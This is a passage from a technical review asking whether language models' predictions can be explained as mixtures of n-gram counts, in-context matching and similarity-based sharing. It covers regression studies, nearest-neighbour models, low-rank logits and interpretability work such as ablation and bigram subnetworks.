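The first was the word's frequency in a large training corpus. The second was its 5-gram score, which measures how often the word follows the four words before it. Where the corpus doesn't contain the five-word sequence, a method called Stupid Backoff drops the earliest word and multiplies the shorter sequence's score by 0.4. If "in a pinch of saffron" never occurs, but "saffron" follows 3% of the occurrences of "a pinch of", the score is 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012.

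The third was the word's similarity to its context. The researchers used ready-made word embeddings, which give similar lists of numbers to words that people use in similar ways. They averaged the lists for the context words and measured the angle between that average and the target word's list. "Saffron" would score high in a sentence about cooking, wherever the cooking words appeared.

A linear regression then combined the three:

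log p(word) ≈ a + b₁ log(frequency) + b₂ log(5-gram score) + b₃ (similarity),

with a new set of four numbers for each model instance. This looks a little like PAQ, which also adds up predictions on a logarithmic scale, but here the weights are the same for every word in the test. The formula also scores only the word that occurred. It doesn't produce a set of probabilities that add up to 1, so it has no log loss and could not compress anything.

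The regression fits best early in training, when R² (the share of the variance it explains) peaks at between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model. Word frequency has its greatest influence at this stage, and the models predict common words largely regardless of context. The fit then drops sharply. It levels off for models with fewer than about half a billion parameters and falls furthest for the largest models, though R² never goes below 0.5. By then the largest models already outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks, so the unexplained part of their predictions grows as they become more capable.

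An R² of 0.5 leaves more room for error than "half explained" suggests. Suppose a model's log probabilities for different words have a standard deviation of 4 bits. With an R² of 0.98, the regression's typical error is 0.6 bits, so its probabilities are typically off by a factor of about 1.5. With an R² of 0.5, the typical error is 2.8 bits, or a factor of 7.

The regression has too few parameters for overfitting to be a concern, and it did equally well on another 39,000 held-out words. The choice of test items is a bigger limitation. They were single sentences, which rarely repeat themselves, so there was almost nothing for in-context matching to find. The researchers also excluded sentences with a capital letter anywhere after the first word, which removes most names, and names are where matching helps most. And if the target is the tenth word, the 5-gram score already uses four of the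 nine words available to the language model. In a long document, the model could use thousands of words that the 5-gram score ignores, so the fit might well be worse.

### From short contexts to longer ones

The regression weights change in the same order in every model. The weight on frequency first rises sharply, then falls while the weight on the 5-gram score rises, and finally both level off. The weight on similarity appears early and persists, even after the regression accounts for the other two predictors, but this correlation can't show whether the networks use similarity as a mechanism.

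Other studies had found that language models learn to use short contexts first. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five copies of a 124-million-parameter transformer, each with a different random initialization and text order. After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". The models' losses on individual tokens correlated most strongly with those of a frequency-only model at about step 1,000, and then with those of 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order.

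At the end of training (step one million), frequency explained 27% of the variance in the models' losses on individual tokens. Adding the 5-gram probability explained another 32%. Context length and three other properties brought the total to only 61%. These results are consistent with those for the smaller models in the 2025 study, and they come from a different test set with contexts of up to 128 tokens.

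In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) went beyond correlations by generating gibberish from n-gram models of Pythia's training data and measuring Pythia's loss on it throughout training. In gibberish from a 1-gram model, each token is drawn at random according to its overall frequency. Nothing else helps predict it, so a network that had learned only these frequencies would predict the tokens as well as possible.

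Pythia's loss on the 1-gram text reached a low point first, followed by its loss on the 2-gram text, both between steps 64 and 256 of a 143,000-step training run. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000, probably because the networks had begun to predict text using patterns that are found in real language but not in this gibberish. Later the losses fell again, at least in the larger models. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, meaning that the networks could now infer the statistics of the gibberish while processing it. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss on 2-gram text decreased from the start of a passage to its end only after step 8,000.

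This is better evidence than a correlation with n-gram scores, because the gibberish removes everything a more sophisticated predictor could use. It shows that a network relies first on token frequencies and then on pairs of tokens, but soon stops relying on them alone. The evidence is weaker for longer contexts. The loss on 3-gram text stopped improving for a while but never rose, and the loss on 4-gram text showed no such effect.

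The peaks also need careful interpretation, because n-gram models of different orders make similar predictions. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured the distance between language models' predictions and 2-gram predictions, and found that it began to fall while the models were still learning word frequencies. Most of that early fall did not come from learning word pairs, since a model that predicts "the" everywhere gets closer to a 2-gram model, which often predicts "the" too. The first sign that the models were learning pairs came later, when their predictions moved away from the word frequencies but still got closer to the 2-gram predictions.

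### Choosing a rule for each context

Unlike a regression, which uses the same weights everywhere, Nguyen's method lets the description change with every token. It uses a large set of rules built from counts in the training data. For each of the last few tokens, up to seven, a rule either keeps the token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches anything.

Given the context "a big red", a rule that keeps all three tokens predicts whatever followed "a big red" in the training data. A rule that drops the middle token uses what followed "a red". A rule that replaces the middle token with a wildcard pools what followed "a big red", "a shiny red" and every other phrase of the form "a * red", which is a crude way to share statistics between similar contexts. There are 13 rules for contexts of up to three tokens, 233 for up to six, and several hundred for up to seven.

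For each context, Nguyen calculated every rule's prediction and picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. The next table shows how often the chosen rule and the transformer ranked the same token highest. TinyStories is a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model.

| Rules allowed, using up to seven tokens | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
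| Keep, drop or wildcard; closest rule chosen | 78.9% | 67.7% |
| Keep or drop; closest rule chosen | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Unbroken run of the latest tokens; closest rule chosen | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Longest run found in the training data | 56.7% | 43.9% |

The bottom row is ordinary back-off, the only method in the table that predicts without using the transformer's output. The row above it has the same rules available, but Nguyen's search can use the transformer's prediction to choose how many tokens to use, and that alone adds about nine percentage points. A method like PPM or context tree weighting might achieve some of that gain without using the transformer's output, since the counts would often indicate that a shorter context was safer, but it is unclear how much.

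The two upper rows add many more rules, so the search has more chances to find a good match by luck. If ten unrelated rules each agree with the transformer on 20% of contexts, at least one will agree on 89% of contexts (1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89), even though none is a good description. Nguyen's rules overlap heavily, and the search compares whole sets of probabilities rather than just the top token, so the real inflation must be smaller. A useful control would be to run the same search against the transformer's predictions for other, unrelated contexts and measure how much agreement it finds.

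A large enough set of rules could match any top choice, so Nguyen also reports how far the rules' full probabilities are from the model's. The measure is total variation distance, the share of probability that a rule misplaces. For the best rules, it averages 0.27 on TinyStories, the easier of the two collections, and 0.39 on Wikipedia, even though these rules are chosen with knowledge of the model's output. For plain back-off, it is 0.47 and 0.60.

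Nguyen calls the agreement on TinyStories remarkably high, given that the transformer's top choice is the correct next token only 69.6% of the time. Agreement and accuracy aren't directly comparable, though, because two predictors could agree on every token even if neither could predict every word of a story.

Nguyen also trained transformers of 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The larger ones predicted the stories better, but their agreement with the best rule hardly changed. In the 2025 regressions, however, the largest models moved furthest from the simple predictors. The different data and range of model sizes may explain this. Nguyen's method also chooses a new rule for each token, which could hide a movement away from simple rules that regressions with fixed weights would show.

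A more promising result is that agreement between models helps predict when the rules work. Nguyen trained five copies of the same transformer on the stories in different orders. Where the copies agreed, a single rule usually described all their predictions well, even if the context was rare in the training data. A context's frequency was a less reliable guide, because the copies could disagree about frequent contexts too. Researchers can check for agreement before searching for the closest rule, but they have to train several transformers to do so.

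### Larger models and human guesses

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared Pythia models with 5-gram scores and with people, using a cloze test, in which people supply the next word of an unfinished sentence. The test had 3,085 sentences, each with at least 100 human answers.

As the models grew from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between their probabilities and the 5-gram scores fell from 0.57 to 0.44. Over the same range, the models' rankings generally moved closer to people's. One of the sentences is "He hated bees and feared encountering a". A 5-gram model predicts the next word from only the previous four, "and feared encountering a", which don't mention bees. The top two predictions of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia were "swarm" and "bee", and both were among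 the five most common human answers.

This doesn't quite match the 2025 study, where larger models mainly lost their correlation with short contexts and ended up about as close to the 5-gram scores as smaller models, or closer. The sentences may explain the difference. Psychologists wrote the cloze sentences to vary how predictable the last word was, and in a sentence like the one about bees, the useful clue comes just before the four words that a 5-gram model uses. Jacobs and Grobol also took their counts from Wikipedia instead of Pythia's training data, which could have lowered the correlations but wouldn't obviously explain the decline with size. The decline does show that a fixed 5-gram model describes larger models less well on sentences of this type. A mixture that included longer contexts, or one that could connect "bees" with "swarm", might not show the same decline.

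### How far back the context helps

None of the counts so far used more than seven tokens of context. If earlier tokens contributed little, a mixture of short-context counts could still come close to a large model's loss.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the loss of four transformers, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, changes with the amount of preceding text. On web pages and Wikipedia articles, the loss per character was still falling at around 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens. On poetry, the loss seems to level off, though at a higher value. Claude Shannon (1951), who asked people to guess the next letter of a text, concluded that the benefit of more context levelled off at about 100 characters.

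On the web pages, the amount of context and the position in the document increase together, so part of the fall in loss could be because the later parts of long pages are easier to predict. For Wikipedia, the researchers cut long articles into separate passages, some of which began partway through an article. The loss fell on these passages too, so position probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

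The gains from distant context also come late in training. When Scheibner and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the loss with little context quickly came close to its final value, while the loss with long contexts kept falling slowly. Chang and colleagues traced an order of learning from single words to 5-grams, so this order seems to continue over much greater distances.

The model may use some of the distant context for copying. As the context grew, the model became nearly certain about a rising share of tokens, which accounted for about half of the fall in its average uncertainty. Copying a name or phrase from earlier in the document would produce that pattern, so a match model like PAQ's might achieve some of the same gain. The other half came from small improvements across the many tokens that remained uncertain, which looks less like copying. More information about the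 topic or the author's style could produce these improvements, but the measurements don't separate these possibilities.

In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took tokens that a language model had predicted correctly, hid most of the context, and gradually restored it until the model again ranked the right token first with a clear lead. In documents thousands of tokens long, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75–80% of cases.

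Both results can be true, because one is a count of tokens and the other is an average in bits. Suppose that distant context makes no difference to 19 tokens out of 20, but cuts the loss on the twentieth from 6 bits to 1. A short context is then enough for 95% of tokens, while the average loss still falls by a quarter of a bit per token. Vakilian and colleagues also left out every token that the model got wrong or was unsure about, and those have the highest losses. When they required the short context to reproduce the model's full set of probabilities, not just its top choice, the model often needed much more text.

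Their result is also less favourable to n-gram models than it sounds. The shortest context they tried was 32 tokens, and most 32-token sequences in a new document appear nowhere else, so a predictor that uses 32 tokens well must do something besides look up the whole sequence.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer a theory of how the useful context grows with the amount of training data. Tokens that stand n places apart are slightly correlated, and the correlation shrinks in proportion to n^(−β). A sample of P tokens can reveal a correlation only if it is larger than the random noise in the sample, which shrinks in proportion to P^(−1/2). Setting the two equal gives the greatest distance at which a model can learn anything from the data:

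n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

As the context length n grows, the gap between the lowest possible loss and its floor also shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ). If a model quickly learns to use everything within the distance n*, its loss above the floor must shrink in proportion to P^(−γ/(2β)), where P is the amount of training data. In TinyStories, β is about 0.88 and γ about 0.325, so ten times as much data should extend the useful context by a factor of 3.7 and remove about 35% of the loss above the floor. The losses of transformers trained on TinyStories and on Wikipedia articles fell at about the predicted rates, with no constants adjusted to fit the exponents.

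Cagnetta and colleagues expect plain n-gram models to fail the assumption about quick learning, because the number of possible contexts multiplies with every extra token and the models learn too slowly within the useful distance. This prediction fits the compression results, in which the transformer's lead over the best mixture without a neural network grew as the file got longer. It might not apply to a mixture that shares statistics between similar contexts. The tests of the law covered useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, so it's an open question whether the law holds for large models trained on trillions of tokens.

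### Two predictors of the same text

The main objection to all of these comparisons is that two methods can agree simply because both predict the same text well. Riechers and colleagues raised this objection about artificial sources.

Two predictors can agree closely just because they estimate the same probabilities. Suppose the true log probabilities of words have a variance of 4, and two predictors each estimate them with errors that have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to each other. Each predictor's output then has a variance of 5, and the two outputs have a covariance of 4, so their correlation is 4/5 and the R² is 0.64. These predictors have only the text in common, but they agree better than the largest language models did with the three simple statistics.

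In the cloze study, Pythia's rankings had a correlation of 0.375 with people's, about twice that of the 5-gram scores, but this doesn't show that people and Pythia find their answers in the same way.

Several details of the 2025 study also point in this direction. From step 80 onwards, the transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models that the researchers trained had correlations of at least 0.93 with one another, despite their different designs. It made little difference whether the counts came from a model's own training corpus or from another one. If the models were reproducing stored counts, counts from their own corpus should have fit better, although two large collections of web text have such similar counts that the difference might be hard to see. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting text may be what shapes these stages.

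The objection is much weaker for the first stage of training. An R² of up to 0.98, mostly due to word frequency, cannot come from a shared target, because predicting common words regardless of context is a bad way to predict English. At that stage the model behaves much like a frequency table. The output version of the claim is therefore best supported early in training, when the models predict worst, and the support weakens as their predictions improve.

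Word frequency keeps a positive weight in the regression even late in training, after accounting for the 5-gram score. Michaelov and colleagues take this to mean that the models give too much probability to common words. They may be right, but frequency also helps correct 5-gram scores, which are noisy where the counts are small, so even a perfect predictor of English would probably show a positive weight.

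Shared mistakes would be more convincing, because the text being predicted can't explain why the model agrees with the counts. An example would be a model that still answers "salt" when asked for any ending to "a pinch of" except the usual one. Michaelov and colleagues point to earlier studies in which larger models kept completing familiar phrases even where the context made the familiar ending wrong, sometimes more often than smaller models did. But Infini-gram correctly predicted more than a fifth of the tokens that Llama 2 predicted worst, which is evidence against shared mistakes. Neither finding shows how many bits are involved, or whether a counting circuit inside the network is responsible.

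## Evidence that models share predictions between similar contexts

Counts help only when an informative part of the context has occurred before, and in new text that part is usually short. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched the 334 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training collection, for phrases from Reddit posts and scientific papers too recent to be in it. The Pile lacked 5% of the two-token sequences and 98% of the ten-token sequences. On average, the longest run of recent tokens that also appeared in the Pile was 4.74 tokens long.

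A larger collection of text can't solve this problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows 125 trillion three-token contexts, so even 334 billion tokens supply only one occurrence for about every 370 possible contexts. Counting works as well as it does because real text repeatedly uses a small fraction of them.

Backing off to a shorter context loses whatever information the dropped tokens contained. A predictor can instead use contexts with different wording but similar continuations. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) shows how much this could help, using an artificial source whose 48 symbols form 16 groups of three synonyms. There are 110,592 possible three-symbol contexts but only 4,096 distinct meanings, so a predictor given the groups would have, on average, 27 times as much evidence about each distinct meaning as about each exact context. However, the predictor isn't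 given the groups and has to learn them.

### Attention as kernel smoothing

Statisticians have had a general method for borrowing from similar cases since 1964, when Nadaraya and Watson proposed it independently. Shalizi shows that attention is a version of it. Take examples x₁ to xₙ with known outcomes y₁ to yₙ, and a function K that measures how similar two examples are. The estimate for a new case x is a weighted average of the known outcomes:

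ŷ = Σ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) / Σ K(xᵢ, x).

Attention uses K(xᵢ, x) = exp(xᵢ · Wx), where W is a learned matrix and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers, xᵢ and Wx, entry by entry and adding the results.

Suppose two numbers describe each context, one for whether it involves an animal and one for whether it involves an injury. The new context, "the vet bandaged the alpaca's", has the numbers 1 and 1, and W leaves them unchanged.

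| Earlier context | Animal, injury | Next token | Score | e to the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the vet bandaged the dog's | 1, 1 | leg | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| the boy stroked the dog's | 1, 0 | head | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| the guest praised the chef's | 0, 0 | soup | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

"Leg" gets a probability of 0.67, even though no earlier context mentioned an alpaca. If W doubled the injury number, the scores would be 3, 1 and 0, and "leg" would get 0.84. The induction circuit is the special case where the score depends only on which tokens match exactly.

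*Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) seems to be the first paper to publish this account of attention. The account leaves out much of what a transformer does. Classical kernel smoothing uses a similarity measure fixed in advance, usually a distance, whereas attention learns W from the outcomes it has to predict (*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction*, 2025). The learned measure can also be asymmetric, with A resembling B more than B resembles A, because attention transforms the two sides of each comparison differently (*Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, 2026).

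In later layers, attention also compares lists that earlier layers have changed, partly through feed-forward networks. Unlike a weighted average, the output of a feed-forward network can fall outside the range of the values it is computed from.

Finally, attention averages over earlier positions in the current text. The training text is no longer available for comparison, as Shalizi notes, so the derivation covers only in-context statistics. A training sentence about a dog's leg can help predict text about the alpaca only if training has stored the sentence's effect in the parameters.

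*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in a mathematical model of text. One factor in each probability is the same for all documents. For example, "Yesterday, the weather was" may lead to "nice" but not to "cat". The other factor depends on the document, so "beer" is more likely in a story set in a bar. Words with similar embeddings have similar effects, so evidence about one is also evidence about the others. Kong and colleagues proved that a transformer can estimate the document's factor by kernel smoothing. Their model of text is a poor model of actual English because it doesn't allow any token to be extremely improbable, while most English tokens are nearly impossible at any given point.

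### Nearest-neighbour language models

A nearest-neighbour language model does keep the training text for comparison. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained transformer over its own training text, 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each position they stored the 1,024 numbers that enter the last layer's feed-forward network, together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, their system finds the 1,024 stored contexts with the closest numbers and gives each a weight of e^(−d), where d is the squared distance. It adds up the weights for each next token, scales the totals to sum to 1, and mixes the result with the transformer's own prediction:

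p(m) = λ p_neighbours(m) + (1 − λ) p_transformer(m).

A value of 0.25 for λ worked best. In one test passage, about a New Zealand rugby team of the 1880s, the word after "a significant impact on the" is "development". The transformer gave that word a probability of 0.124. Nearly all the weight among the neighbours went to a stored context about the same team, which was also followed by "development", so the neighbours gave the word a probability of 0.998. A three-word match alone would not have singled out that context, because several others also ended in "impact on the". The mixture gives "development" a probability of 0.34, which cuts the loss from 3.0 bits to 1.5.

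Over the whole test set, perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12, which saves 0.21 bits per token, or 5%. On the validation text, the neighbours lowered perplexity by 1.9 points, compared with only 0.2 from mixing in an n-gram model. Infini-gram's counts helped GPT-J more, but they came from a collection thousands of times larger.

Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a transformer on 100 million tokens and then let it look up similar contexts in a dataset of 3 billion. Its perplexity fell from 19.59 to 13.73, which beat the 15.17 of a transformer trained on all 3 billion. They concluded that learning which contexts are similar may be easier than learning to predict the next word. This supports the mixture claim somewhat, because the predictions relied heavily on a table of examples. But a transformer supplied the measure of similarity and also contributed to each prediction.

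It is less clear why the neighbours helped when they came from text the transformer had already been trained on. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, replaced about 150 million stored contexts with a second output layer containing one learned vector for each of 33,000 tokens. This recovered about 55% of the gain. Like the stored contexts, the new layer used activations from before the last feed-forward network, while the ordinary output layer uses those from after it. So more than half of the gain seems to come from averaging two predictions made at different points in the same network, which requires no stored examples.

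An approximate search, which sometimes misses the closest contexts, gave a lower perplexity than an exact search (19.17 versus 19.74). This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the benefit comes from finding the most similar context possible. Xu and colleagues suggest that the imprecision prevents overfitting.

Still, the stored examples probably matter. Perplexity kept falling as the researchers added more of them, and giving each token several learned vectors did not close the gap. Mixing in a second transformer that had overfitted the training text did not help either. The remaining 45% of the gain may therefore reflect examples that the transformer had seen but not fully learned.

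### The low-rank matrix of logits

If a model shares predictions between contexts, its outputs after different contexts should be related. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for such relations in a large matrix of logits, the scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. Each row is a context, and each column is a continuation paired with a possible next token. The entry for the context "the vet bandaged the", the continuation "dog's" and the token "leg" is the model's score for "leg" after "the vet bandaged the dog's", minus its average score for all tokens.

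The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows from which weighted sums can produce all the others. The rows (2, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (4, 1, 3) have rank 2, because the third is twice the first plus the second. If a matrix with a row for each of thousands of contexts had a low rank, the model's predictions after a few contexts would be enough to work out its predictions after all the others.

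For a single next token, the matrix's rank can't exceed the number of values entering the output layer, but longer continuations have no such built-in limit. Golowich and colleagues used up to 10,000 contexts and 10,000 continuations, with 50 likely tokens for each continuation. They broke each matrix into components, ordered from largest to smallest. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, the size of the i-th component was roughly proportional to i^(−0.536). Any decay exponent above 1/2 means a fixed number of components can reach a given accuracy, however large the matrix grows. A smaller OLMo model had an exponent of only 0.374 before training, so training creates this structure.

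But "low" can still mean very large. The error depends on the squares of the omitted components, and those squares shrink very slowly because the exponent is so close to 1/2. If the same law held for an unlimited matrix, capturing 90% of the squared total would take about 40 trillion components.

The researchers also used the relations between rows to generate text. They chose a target prompt from Wikipedia and found weights that made its row approximately a weighted sum of the rows for other prompts. To generate each token, they attached the text so far to every one of the other prompts, ran the model on all of them, and combined the logits using those weights. They repeated the test with prompts and continuations made of scrambled tokens. The table gives the KL divergence from the model's real predictions for the target, added up over 15 tokens:

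| Method | Other Wikipedia prompts | Scrambled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of other prompts | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| Same, with weights fitted to the first token only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| The model with a context of 5 tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |
| An earlier training checkpoint | 6.46 | 6.55 |

The result holds even with nonsense prompts, which makes it weaker evidence that models share predictions between similar contexts, because a scrambled prompt doesn't resemble the target in any ordinary sense. However, the two contexts with the closest rows usually had related meanings, which fits the sharing idea better.

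The weighted sum is also not a simple substitute for the model. Each component requires running the full model on another prompt, and the researchers fitted the weights using the model's outputs for the target itself. They expect a different model could supply the weights, since similar relations between contexts appeared in several models.

The low-rank structure may come largely from language. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) reports that the next-token frequencies in training text are also close to low rank, at least for the contexts it sampled. If so, any good predictor of such text would have fairly low-rank outputs, whatever its method.

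### Analogy in word formation

Word endings allow a more specific test, because different methods of generalizing predict different mistakes. English adjectives in -able form nouns with -ity ("availability") and those in -ish with -ness ("selfishness"), but adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either ending. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, invented 50 adjectives for each of these four endings and checked which noun GPT-J gave a higher probability. They compared its choices with those of two simpler programs that had learned from the words in GPT-J's training data. One extracts rules, such as "add -ity after -tive". The other stores all the known words and picks the noun ending whose examples have the highest total similarity to the new adjective. This is close to kernel smoothing, with similarity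 based on the form of the word.

For "pepulative", the rule program predicted the suffix -ity. Most similar adjectives also take -ity, but "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training data and "manipulativity" only 26. When the analogy program counted every occurrence of a word, it predicted -ness, and so did GPT-J.

The two programs matched GPT-J equally well on the regular endings, -able and -ish. For -ous, the analogy program matched GPT-J on 70% of the words and the better version of the rule program on 66%. For -ive, the figures were 69% and 66%, too close to show which program fits better. Random guessing between the two options would match half the time, so even the better program leaves much of GPT-J's behaviour unexplained.

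Hofmann and colleagues also found that GPT-J was more confident about frequent nouns than rare ones, even for the most regular endings. They take this as proof that GPT-J uses no rules here, since a rule would apply equally to all words. That conclusion seems too strong, because a network could learn a rule and also remember individual words.

The role of repetition is clearer. An analogy model that counts every occurrence of a word fits GPT-J best, while one that counts each word once best fits the choices of 22 human volunteers. On the two irregular endings, GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers even less often than GPT-J did. In this respect, the models behave more like plain counting than like Kneser-Ney smoothing, which counts distinct contexts instead of occurrences.

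### Mistakes within the right category

Sharing should also make models err by predicting combinations that never occurred but would be reasonable if similar tokens were interchangeable. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, observed such errors in transformers trained on an artificial grammar. Every sentence has one token from each of four categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order, and an extra token at the beginning or end. Each category has 40 tokens. P and Q each divide into four groups of ten, and a token from a P group is always followed by one from the matching Q group.

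Partway through training, one model's 40 most probable tokens after a P token were the 40 Q tokens, with the four groups mixed together. Thirty of these Q tokens had never followed that P token in training. Tokens from M, N and P had never followed it either, but the model ranked all of them lower. The correct groups emerged later. On average, 100 separately trained models also learned broad categories before narrow ones.

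A table of token pairs would behave differently. It would rule out the wrong Q groups after seeing enough pairs, and if it backed off to overall frequencies, it would also give probability to M, N and P tokens. The models must have treated the P tokens as similar before learning how they differed. But these networks had a single layer and represented each token with four numbers, which makes it hard to treat 170 tokens separately. A larger network might share predictions between tokens less at the start.

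### Whether sharing is a simple mechanism

These findings make it likely that language models generalize across similar contexts, but they don't show that "similar" has a simple definition. Without one, kernel smoothing can explain any prediction, as can a mixture with unrestricted weights. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that attention can learn a very broad class of similarity measures, including asymmetric ones.

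Nearest-neighbour models show how serious this objection is. Their lookup and averaging are simple, but computing the 1,024 numbers that represent a context takes nearly the whole transformer. Khandelwal and colleagues tried numbers from several points in the last layer, and the inputs to its feed-forward network worked best. Only that network and the output layer come after this point. If the similarity measure needs all the earlier computation, it contains the difficult part of prediction, which remains unexplained, and the system is not a mixture in the strict sense.

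Researchers can study a learned measure of similarity and look for one that does nearly the same job with less storage or computation. The lists of numbers that represent contexts compress well. When Khandelwal and colleagues computed distances from a 64-byte version of each list, they kept about three quarters of the improvement in perplexity. Storing similarity information therefore takes little space, but measuring similarity for a new context still takes a lot of computation.

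Counts of what follows each context may explain part of the learned similarity measure. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) derives the arrangement of word and context embeddings from a matrix of which words follow which contexts. Contexts with similar continuations end up close together, so animal contexts form one cluster and plant contexts another. But most long contexts are new, so they are not in the matrix. The paper's account does not explain how a model uses the words of a new context to place it among the others.

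Golowich and colleagues proved that a model with exactly low-rank logits is equivalent to a simple recurrent system, which keeps a short list of numbers and multiplies it by a different matrix for each token it reads. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) gives a method for learning to approximate such a model from its logits, using a limited set of contexts as a basis. The recurrent system's computation is much more uniform than a transformer's, but not necessarily smaller. With a list of 500 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrices would have 12.5 billion entries, even if each token's matrix were the same at every position.

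Simpler measures of similarity already explain some of the behaviour. Examples are Nguyen's wildcards, the partial matches in induction heads, the average of word embeddings that helped predict language models' outputs, and the analogy program's comparison of word forms. Each could replace the transformer's measure in a nearest-neighbour model, and the loss of accuracy would show how much of the transformer's measure it captures. The n-gram comparison roughly indicates the low end of the scale, since matching only the last few words produced about a tenth of the improvement.

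## Evidence from inside the models

If the internal version of the mixture claim is right, researchers should be able to find separate parts of a trained network that do the matching, blending and sharing. They look for these parts by recording and changing the numbers inside the network while it processes text.

### Probes, ablations and attribution graphs

A linear probe tests whether a network's internal state contains particular information. Researchers record the values of the residual stream at one layer for many tokens, then fit a weighted sum of those values to predict some property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural. If the same weights also predict the property in new text, the information is present in an easily readable form, though the network may not use it.

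Ablation tests whether the network relies on a particular part. Researchers set the part's output to zero, or replace it with its average output over other texts, and measure how much worse the model predicts. Using the average is usually safer, because zeroing the output can put the rest of the network into a state that never came up in training. A good study also ablates the same number of randomly chosen parts for comparison.

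Attribution graphs trace one output back through the network. In the version that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers first train a substitute for the feed-forward networks. The substitute has many features, only a few of which are active on any one token, and they are easier to label than the original network's activity. The attention weights stay fixed at the values they had for the prompt, so the researchers can calculate how much each feature directly adds to later ones. The graph keeps the features and links that contribute most to the output. To check the graph, the researchers change some of those features in the real model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar tracing method that uses the network's own neurons instead of a substitute.

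These methods can also find structure that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper warns that probes, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

### Mixture and composition

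Every attention head and feed-forward neuron in a transformer adds its output to the same running sum, from which the model computes its final scores. A researcher can therefore list how much each part added to the score for "Paris", which can make the model look like a mixture. But this is possible for any transformer, whatever it computes, so it isn't evidence that the model combines simple mechanisms. It is more useful to ask how each part computes what it adds.

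In a mixture, each part works out its vote from the text without help from the others. In a composition, one part's output is another part's input. Ablation can help tell them apart. Suppose parts A and B together raise the correct token's score by 3. The table shows how far the score would fall under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B vote separately | 1 | 2 | 3 |
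| B needs A's output | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Either can do the whole job | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If PAQ's mixing weights stayed fixed, its predictors' separate contributions would simply add up, but those of a transformer's attention heads often don't. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that the benefit a model gets from earlier text depends in a complicated way on which heads are missing.

Even matching requires more than one attention head, because an induction head depends on information that an earlier head has copied. A transformer can therefore be described as a mixture only of whole circuits, each of which may contain several parts working in sequence.

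### A bigram model inside the network

A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for one inside trained transformers. They froze the weights and learned a mask that set most of them to zero. They trained the mask to make the remaining network's predictions close to a bigram model's while keeping few weights.

In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, a subnetwork of 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, was enough to closely match a bigram model. Its losses on individual tokens had a correlation of 0.959 with the bigram model's, compared with 0.632 for the full Pythia model. About 10 million weights gave nearly the best correlation at every model size tested, so larger models do not seem to need more weights for bigram prediction.

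When Chang and Bergen removed the bigram weights, the models' predictions became drastically worse, and when generating text they repeated one common token. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect.

The bigram weights clearly matter, but removing them does more damage than the mixture claim implies. If Pythia's longer-context predictors worked separately, they should have kept working without those weights, just as PPM would still compress text reasonably well without its counts for one-character contexts. More likely, later layers build on what the bigram weights produce. The largest share of those weights is in the first feed-forward network, and it is also in the first layer that the residual stream shifts sharply from representing the current token towards representing the next one.

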